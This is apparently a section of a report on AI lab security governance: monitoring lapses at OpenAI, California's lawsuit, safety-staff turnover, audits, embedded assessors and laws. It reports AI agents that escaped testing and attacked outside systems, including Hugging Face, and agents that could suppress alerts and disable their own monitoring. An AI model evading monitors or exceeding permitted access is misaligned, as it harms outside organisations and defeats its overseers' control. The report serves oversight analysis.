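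After the break-in, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The researchers' judgement evidently did not determine what the company did. The researchers may have asked for the monitoring and been refused, or engineers may not have built it yet.

Outside researchers had similar trouble. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Frenkel and colleagues write that the report languished in OpenAI's official programme for such reports until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey, the CISO, and friends at the company. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

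OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes security reports seriously, has internal channels for safety concerns, and acted immediately on the flaws that independent researchers raised. This is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account, unless Pusateri meant that OpenAI acted as soon as the right engineers saw the report.

### The Reuters investigation

Reuters traced the complaints back further in its November 2026 investigation, which NDTV carried. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that some staff were raising security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to top executives and the board, arguing that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology with relative ease. Besides the shared code repository, they worried about research documents on Slack and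 on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

Three of the five described a lapse in security reviews of internal tools, which closely matches one of the four signs. OpenAI's reply that it "now" conducts such reviews does not dispute their account of the past. Reuters does not say whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the tools. If the security team was, researchers could change the tools without its consent, and if nobody was, OpenAI had failed to assign the responsibility.

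#### The 2023 memo and intrusion

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote his memo about Chinese infiltration in 2023, the year an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messages. Reuters reports that the intruder took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If both accounts are true, every employee could read details of GPT-4 that were worth stealing, which is roughly what staff were complaining about.

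*Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), from the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reports that OpenAI executives told staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not announce it publicly, because it had not affected user or partner data. They did not inform the FBI, because they believed the intruder had no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner told management that the company was doing too little to keep foreign attackers out. He left in spring 2024 and says OpenAI fired him for speaking up. The company denies that this was the reason and disputes what he has since said about its work.

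The episode is weak evidence that those responsible for security lacked authority. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety and was not responsible for the company's security. The executives had at least considered the intrusion and had reasons for keeping it private. The episode is better evidence of what the board knew, because some members received the memo later in 2023. However, OpenAI remade its board after Altman's brief dismissal that November, so those members may have left. Reuters does not report what they did with the memo.

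#### OpenAI's reply and the unnamed sources

When Reuters asked about staff concerns that management had not acted on, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann described the current security programme, saying that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". Reuters' sources were mostly describing earlier years, some before Stuckey joined in October 2024, so both accounts could be accurate.

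OpenAI also announced another internal "security sprint" after Reuters asked for comment. In the post, which Mediafax reproduces, the company more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws and offered up to $172,000 for exceptional ones. It had paid $500 to Objective-See and $6,500 to Hacktron, whose researchers had got into its internal systems in July. Larger rewards should bring in more warnings, but OpenAI also needs people with the time and authority to act on them.

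All five unnamed sources described the early concerns and the shared repository, and three described the memo and the unreviewed tools. Only one said that a quarter of engineers were moved to security, but OpenAI has confirmed that figure, which suggests that at least that source was well informed.

The sources are less reliable on motives. Some staff concluded from their meetings that management cared more about its rivals than about security, but employees who were satisfied with the response had little reason to talk to a reporter. The five may also include people who spoke to The New York Times, so the two investigations may not be independent. The emails are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. But neither article describes a security executive who asked for a specific measure and was refused, which would be the clearest evidence of limited authority.

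### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. No court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

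California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. It also calls the company's testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

#### Culture and authority in the complaint

California blames the Hugging Face attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development before safety and accountability. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The promises OpenAI allegedly broke include the continuous monitoring described in the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

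An allegation about culture does not show who lacked power. If OpenAI's leaders knew of the danger and could have slowed the tests but chose not to, they had enough authority and used it badly. If the staff in charge of monitoring could not get the monitoring built before testing began, they had too little authority. In the complaint's introduction, the state attributes the decisions to OpenAI as a whole, so readers cannot tell from it which explanation applies.

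The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Someone must have seen a sign to ignore it, while a missed sign suggests poor monitoring or staff who did not pass on what they knew. OpenAI's timeline of June and July includes both ignored and missed signs.

Bonta also notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story. Monitoring staff can hardly be responsible for catching misbehaviour if the agents they watch can disable the monitoring.

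#### What the 80 incidents are

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that its agents had slipped out of control more than 80 times in tests. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An attack by hundreds of agents and a single agent's visit to a forbidden website might each count as one incident. Without a list of the incidents, outsiders can't tell how serious they were or how many a security team with more power would have prevented.

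The state says it tried to get such details. It served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In the complaint, the state says it received little more than public information, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Attorney General Bonta's office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

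Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. He objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

#### Whether staff feel free to warn

KPBS reports that California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), a group of nine current and former employees had already complained that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

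OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. In an open letter, they warned that their firing was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still defends the dismissals but said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

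If employees become afraid to object, they write fewer warnings, so fewer go unanswered even though the danger has not fallen. A low number of written warnings may therefore mean that a company is well run or that its staff have learned not to write them.

#### What the suit could bring out

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. It could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

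The case could also produce better evidence about who had authority. If it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, OpenAI's emails and incident records could show who asked for better monitoring, who refused and why. A settlement before then might keep those records private.

### Comparable evidence at other developers

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and four other incidents. It alleges that OpenAI's models tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian health database, and that Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach vote counts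 in Georgia. These claims are also unproved, and they concern what the models did, not whether responsible staff had tried to prevent it.

The table compares the public evidence about each developer.

| Developer | Evidence of failures | Evidence that responsible staff lacked power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 80 losses of control by its own count | Emails, current and former staff, and its admission about monitoring |
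| Anthropic | Models that attacked outside systems; a breach of its Slack | No comparable public account |
| Google | Models that escaped tests; an engineer's theft of secrets | One current and one former DeepMind employee signed a 2024 letter seeking protection for whistleblowers |
| Meta | Models that escaped tests | No comparable public account |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner, is a defendant in the private suit | No comparable public account |

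A researcher resigned from Anthropic after the Hugging Face attack and issued dire warnings about AI, KJZZ reports. His warnings were about where the technology is heading, not whether Anthropic had refused him a security measure.

ITPro reported that misconfigurations by Irregular, an outside testing firm, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the report is correct, each developer was responsible for tests whose settings a contractor controlled. But a developer can inspect those settings or refuse to run the test, so it has more power than a security employee whose managers overrule her.

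OpenAI is prominent partly because of how much people have looked for and disclosed. KJZZ reports that the company has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying affected organisations, and a company that searches harder finds more. In a hypothetical example, one developer has 100 incidents and checks 80% of its records, while another has 400 and checks 10%. If each finds incidents in proportion to the records it checks, the safer developer reports 80 incidents and the other reports 40.

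OpenAI has not been fully open either, since it gave the state a higher count than it had given the public. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He has sued only OpenAI, possibly because he has stronger evidence against it or because the inquiry into Anthropic is unfinished.

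Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longstanding critic, told Frenkel and colleagues that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which he thought had very bad security and sloppy training practices. He added that other AI companies were not much better. The emails and OpenAI's admission support his low opinion of its practices before July 2026, but they do not show that OpenAI was worse than its rivals. So little is public about some developers, such as xAI, that a lack of complaints about them is not evidence of good practices.

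## Turnover in the posts that hold these powers

Some authority depends more on the person than on the post, and it ends when that person leaves. OpenAI's superalignment team lost most of its influence over compute when Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work. Turnover can therefore weaken control even if the written rules stay the same.

### Who held the posts from 2023 to 2026

Head of preparedness is the OpenAI post that has changed hands most often. Aleksander Mądry led the Preparedness team from its creation in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it, according to Obsolete. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. Around March 2025 Candela left the post to become an "intern" on a healthcare team, because he wanted to build things again after years in management. OpenAI then spread the work across several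 teams and had no head of preparedness for about ten months.

OpenAI advertised the safety job in December 2025. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro got it in February. He led the team for about five months, according to The Next Web, and now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.

Sources conflict on who was OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) when Matt Knight resigned in January 2026. Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026) gives Knight that title, but Reuters, carried by NDTV, reports that Dane Stuckey joined as CISO in October 2024. Knight was OpenAI's first security hire and had more recently led security products and research. He probably ran the company's security until Stuckey arrived and then focused on products.

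| OpenAI post | Holder | In post | What followed | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | Start unclear, to 2024 | Heidecke | Left for a startup, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Jain, as interim head | None reported |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain | From July 2026 | No permanent appointment reported | |
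| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | 2023 to July 2024 | Candela | Reassigned to AI reasoning |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Vacant for about ten months | Wanted hands-on work |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to about July 2026 | Research leaders under Jain | Moved to work on self-improving AI |
| Security | Matt Knight | 2020 to October 2024 or January 2026 | Stuckey | Had finished launching Aardvark, a security product |
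| Security | Dane Stuckey | From October 2024 | Still in post in November 2026 | |

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in late 2026, does not belong in the table because he probably led one team within the larger safety systems group. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says he became leader of the Safety Systems team in 2024, but Heidecke took over safety systems the same year. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* gives Robinson's title as safety transparency lead, which fits his work on the reports OpenAI publishes about its models.

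There is much less evidence about turnover at other developers. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan would succeed Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, as responsible scaling officer. This report has no reliable dates for Anthropic's security chiefs, or for the equivalent safety and security posts at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The missing dates do not mean those posts are stable.

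### Tenure compared with other industries

The figures usually quoted for CISO tenure in other industries range from about a year and a half to four years or more. They are only a rough guide, because some measure completed tenures while others measure how long current CISOs have been in post so far. If every CISO served exactly four years and their start dates were spread evenly, current CISOs would have served two years on average, half the full tenure.

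By November 2026 Stuckey had been CISO for 25 months, which is unremarkable by either measure. Knight led security for about four years if he handed over in October 2024. OpenAI's security post therefore looks at least as stable as the same post elsewhere, though two people are too few for a useful average.

Obsolete dates the preparedness team's creation to December 2023, so Mądry led it for about seven months, Candela for about eight, and Scandinaro for five or six. Their average tenure was roughly seven months, well below even the shortest figures for CISOs. The post was vacant for nearly a third of the time between December 2023 and the end of July 2026. However, a head of preparedness does a different job from a CISO, and the first few holders of a new post may move on sooner while a company works out what the job is.

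Heidecke ran safety systems for roughly two years. Weng's start date is missing and Jain still holds the job, so an average tenure would mean little.

### How a change of holder weakens control

Controls can weaken without anyone breaking a rule, for example if a CISO resigns and her company takes six months to replace her.

The departing CISO was one of three people who could approve access to stored model weights, and each request needed two approvals. The company correctly disables her account, but nobody appoints a third approver. If each approver is available on 80% of days, the share of days when at least two are available falls from about 90% to 64%, so requests now stall on more than a third of days. A research manager with a deadline asks the owner of the access policy to accept one approval until the new CISO arrives, and the owner agrees.

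A chief information security officer (CISO) might leave while seven security exceptions are open, with the review reminders still going to her old mailbox. If the exceptions expire automatically, the seven teams have to request them again, which is inconvenient but safe. If the exceptions continue until someone reviews them, all seven could still be in force months later.

Her deputy becomes interim CISO. In June he wants to refuse a training run, but he has applied for the permanent job, and the head of research will help choose who gets it. If he refuses, the head of research can also wait and ask the next CISO. The deputy approves the run with weaker conditions than he thinks it needs.

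In September the new CISO finds a rule that blocks a popular software library. His predecessor wrote it after an agent used the library to reach the internet, but she explained why only in conversation. The rule slows researchers down and he can't identify anything it protects against, so he removes it.

A company can prevent most of this at little expense. It can attach approvals to posts instead of named people, and let exceptions expire unless someone renews them. It can also confirm in writing that an interim head has the full powers of the post, and record beside each restriction why it exists and when it would be safe to remove. None of these measures does much to transfer personal influence to a successor. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, his successor could take over the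 job without having the same influence.

Frequent handovers also compound the loss of knowledge. If each one passed on 80% of the unwritten reasons behind a company's rules, 41% would remain after four. OpenAI's preparedness work has changed hands about four times, going to Candela, then to several teams, then to Scandinaro, and then to the research leaders under Jain.

Only a few people at OpenAI seem to have had some of the knowledge about its safety work. Another former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI created in May 2024 originally included five senior staff: Mądry, Weng, Knight, John Schulman and Jakub Pachocki. By April 2025 three of them had left the company or changed jobs, and Knight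 left in January 2026. Only Pachocki, the chief scientist, is still in a similar role.

Most of the people who knew how OpenAI's pledge of compute to superalignment worked have also left the company. The team's leaders left in May 2024, and Mira Murati, who had helped decide the team's requests for compute, left that autumn. The people who judge whether OpenAI has kept the pledge may therefore have to reconstruct what it meant.

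The danger that an interim head will lack influence is harder to see in practice. According to The Next Web, Jain became interim head of safety systems in July 2026 while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. OpenAI has not said whether that search has ended. Jain publicly explained the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests she had some influence, although she may have been explaining a decision that her superiors had made.

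### Other explanations for the turnover

Posts outside safety also change hands quickly at OpenAI. Mint lists ten other senior people who left in 2026, and only three of them, the head of ethics, the head of safety systems and the chief futurist, had jobs close to safety. The rest mostly worked on products, operations, sales and marketing. UA.News' *Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to join OpenAI* reports that the top communications job had no permanent holder from January until early December, slightly longer than the preparedness post was vacant. OpenAI had offered Hazelbaker the job in the spring and she had declined, so a long vacancy can simply mean that the preferred candidate said no.

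This makes it less likely that OpenAI was deliberately neglecting safety, but it doesn't make the vacancies harmless. A company can more easily go a year without a communications chief than without someone who can refuse a dangerous training run. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

Fast growth can produce short tenures even if nobody leaves. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double the number a few months earlier, so more than half of its staff had been there for only months. This causes some of the same trouble as turnover, because most employees weren't there when the company decided its older restrictions. But all seven co-founders were still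 there, so new staff could at least ask them about those decisions.

Growth also creates new posts and moves people between them. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, moved to help lead a new unit for experimental products, and Ami Vora, who had joined in December, replaced him. Krieger stayed at the company, so Vora could still ask him about his old job, which is much harder after someone leaves for a rival.

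Developers also hire from one another. Scandinaro worked at Google DeepMind from September 2022 to May 2025 and then at Anthropic until February 2026, according to Mint's *Things to move fast*. OpenAI filled its vacancy with someone who had spent about nine months on Anthropic's safety staff. Schulman, who led alignment at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and left for Murati's startup the following February. These moves keep general expertise within the industry and may spread good practice, but the old employer loses someone who knew its systems, and the new one has to wait while the recruit learns different ones.

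Some turnover is deliberate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rotates its leadership in one-year terms. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Fixed terms also let everyone prepare for the handover and give the leader a reason to keep good records. When the spokesperson described the system, Sandhini Agarwal had led the group since about February 2025. She left OpenAI 17 months later, so either she served longer than one term or someone had already replaced her. OpenAI has not said publicly who leads the group now.

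Replacing someone can also be the right remedy. A CISO who has let exceptions accumulate may find it hard to end them, and a newcomer may question permissions that everyone else has stopped noticing. Stuckey may have introduced OpenAI's regular security reviews of its internal tools, but the company has not said when they began.

Sometimes people leave because controls are already weak. Robinson argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only when they emerge. He said he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible. When someone leaves because their authority is limited, keeping them in the same job with the same powers would change little.

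### Whether any departure harmed security

To show that a departure harmed security, an investigator would have to establish that:

- a particular control worked before the person left;
- it failed afterwards because nobody took over their task, or because the successor could not do it;
- the failure contributed to an incident or left a serious weakness open;
- similar controls whose owners had stayed did not fail at the same time.

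Access logs and handover notes could establish most of this, but developers don't publish them. No case on the public record meets the test.

Heidecke's departure was the closest in time to an incident. According to PYMNTS, Wired reported it on 10 July 2026, three days after OpenAI restarted its cyber tests and one day before its agents began their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore cannot have removed him because of the attack. The controls were already failing while he was in post, since the first sighting of the agents' message board and the warnings about monitoring came earlier. A change of leadership that week could still have distracted the people who should have questioned the restart, but no published account gives Heidecke or Jain a part in the restart.

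The long vacancy in preparedness may be another case. Weeks after Candela changed jobs in 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one. Nothing suggests that Candela would have insisted on a report, and the omission concerned what OpenAI published rather than how well it protected its systems. That month OpenAI also published its revised *Preparedness Framework*, which Candela had helped to prepare, so at least some of his work survived his move.

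The events of August 2026 count against the claim that losing a head of preparedness disabled the preparedness function. OpenAI judged Astra's cyber capability about a week after the preparedness team reportedly ended, and the team had existed to make that kind of judgement. The Next Web cautions that the order of events does not prove a connection, and the old team may have designed the tests or started them before July. OpenAI's judgements of models that the new research leaders assess from the beginning will be better evidence.

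Turnover among security chiefs cannot explain the weaknesses that OpenAI's staff complained about before ChatGPT's launch, because nobody had yet replaced Knight.

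## Audits, outside assessors and legal duties

Executives can correct limited authority and careless handovers themselves once they learn of them, but the staff who know often report to the managers who caused the problem. Most remedies therefore bring in a reviewer who does not answer to the executives in charge of the models. These remedies differ in who can require them, what the reviewer may see, and whether the reviewer can stop anything.

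### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's own controls work and report to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace the practice to the 1930s and call it standard in listed companies, finance and government. At AI developers, they found mostly security certificates and outside tests of particular models, with little evidence that anyone checked how the whole company was governed.

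Internal auditors are usually employees of the company they audit, so their independence depends on whom they report to. The chief audit executive, who leads the team, proposes an audit plan and the board approves it. Under the profession's standards, the board must also approve hiring or removing that executive. A head of research who disliked a finding could complain, but could not cancel the next audit or replace the auditor. This protection depends on the quality of the board, and Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning by the researcher Jonas Schuett that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

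They divide the possible scope into three levels:

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities, and filters on a model's output, are reliable | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response, protection of weights | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who may decide, escalate and override; the work of safety committees | Slowly | Low |

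System and governance audits would reveal most about limited authority and staff turnover. An auditor could list every open security exception and ask who has the power to end it, or visit the night shift and ask the engineer on duty to show she can stop a test job.

Gomez and colleagues expect findings about governance to stay current longest because decision rights seldom change. They have changed more often at OpenAI, which changed who was responsible for safety in March, July and August 2026. Findings about models would go out of date even sooner. If a developer released a major model every 110 days, an interval Gomez and colleagues cite for the industry, auditors who examined one model a year would examine fewer than one in three of its major models. More frequent audits would cover more models but take more of the safety and engineering teams' time.

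A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because employees can handle the most sensitive material while outsiders add expertise and credibility. An auditor who can read everything is a target for thieves. The developer can reduce that risk with time limits on access or a "clean room", a controlled place for examining sensitive material.

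Internal auditors cannot stop a training run, but they can tell the board, which can order executives to stop it. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring wrote to executives, whereas an audit finding on the same gap would also have gone to the directors. Informing directors does not guarantee that they will act, however. OpenAI's board had heard security worries from staff in earlier years, with no known result.

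### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised such assessors "employee-like access". Ten days later, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published seven principles for their work, one of which would give a developer time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them.

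OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued the company. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

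| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | One run; a broader test of monitoring is not yet fully agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
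| Goodfire | Training runs, by looking inside the models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

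The rules are stricter for information from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the report. Readers would then know that something was missing, though perhaps not how serious it was.

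OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This seriously limits Apollo's ability to find out who lacks authority, because the best witnesses are employees whom managers have overruled. Those employees would have to speak to Apollo with OpenAI's knowledge, soon after the company dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

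Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Messages there might show who approved the restart of cyber tests in July and what information they had. OpenAI has some reason for caution, since Slack also contains secrets unrelated to any assessment, but it could let assessors search only the messages about one incident.

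Other objections concern who sets the terms. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about its verdict, but the article takes several of the restrictions from the assessors' own announcements. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says he saw outside auditors in his last week negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. He is also in dispute with the company, but the published terms support his account.

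OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A narrow scope also has advantages when time is short. Six people studying four claims for four months can check far more of the evidence themselves than the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could. Those researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

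Mowshowitz points out, however, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors may discover that a model tried to evade its monitors, but nobody has asked them to find out who could have switched the monitors off. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 comes closest to checking OpenAI's practices, because it would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

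### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was already getting employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

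Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted information. Because the findings can cover practices, METR can report on how Anthropic makes decisions, a subject that OpenAI's four projects largely leave out.

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its design). Architecture is a trade secret, but it can also affect safety, as the researchers dismissed by OpenAI had warned. If Anthropic adopted a design that was harder to control, METR might see the resulting behaviour but be unable to examine the cause.

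Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get less. The company is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, used by SecureBio | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; redactions open to public challenge |
| Highest, used by METR | Employee-like | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. For now, Anthropic could block publication of an unwelcome review of one of its gravest risks.

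METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before it got this access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assessed the dangers of letting AI automate research, partly by surveying staff about how they used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The review is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access, but Anthropic remained free to act on its own conclusion.

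Outside assessors' dependence on developers for access is a bigger problem than money. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no payment for this work, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. METR also reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing any one developer's goodwill, but it could not assess that developer's unreleased models without permission.

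METR's pilot review of several companies earlier in 2026 depended on their permission to use private information. None of the companies could approve the final text, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that each could drop out silently before giving that permission. A reader could not tell whether a missing company had never joined or had left after seeing an embarrassing result. A better agreement would let the assessor announce any withdrawal.

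### What the EU and the states require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest in asking developers to assign responsibility. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Commitment 8, signatories must define who oversees systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models), who manages it and who provides assurance that the controls are adequate. The assurance goes to the board or an equivalent body, as Gomez and colleagues explain, and the company decides how to organise and staff the work.

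The commitment also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities suitable resources, including "computational resources". OpenAI's superalignment team could have used such a rule in its disputes over processors. But the code sets no amount, so a company could argue that a small share of its compute was suitable.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The EU's code of practice asks signatories to state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that providers protect staff from retaliation for reporting systemic risks to the authorities.

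Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without saying what this means in practice. A developer could call either METR's position at Anthropic or Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI "appropriate".

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, examine a model, impose fines, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, though such an order would not halt a training run in the United States.

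California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The company chooses those practices. If its framework says the engineer on duty may stop any run, the company can break the law by overruling that engineer. A breach is much harder to prove if the framework says only that "we" will stop dangerous work. The law therefore gives a company's lawyers some reason to avoid naming specific positions.

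SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and send quarterly reports to officers and directors.

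If the two OpenAI employees had used such a channel, their warning should have reached the board. But an engineer outside the safety teams who noticed the same gap might not qualify for protection. The law also does not list journalists or outside safety organisations as protected recipients, so it probably would not have covered the disclosure that OpenAI accused the three researchers of making. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company that spends billions on compute.

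New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places duties similar to California's on large developers, but gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and read what they file.

### The White House Accord

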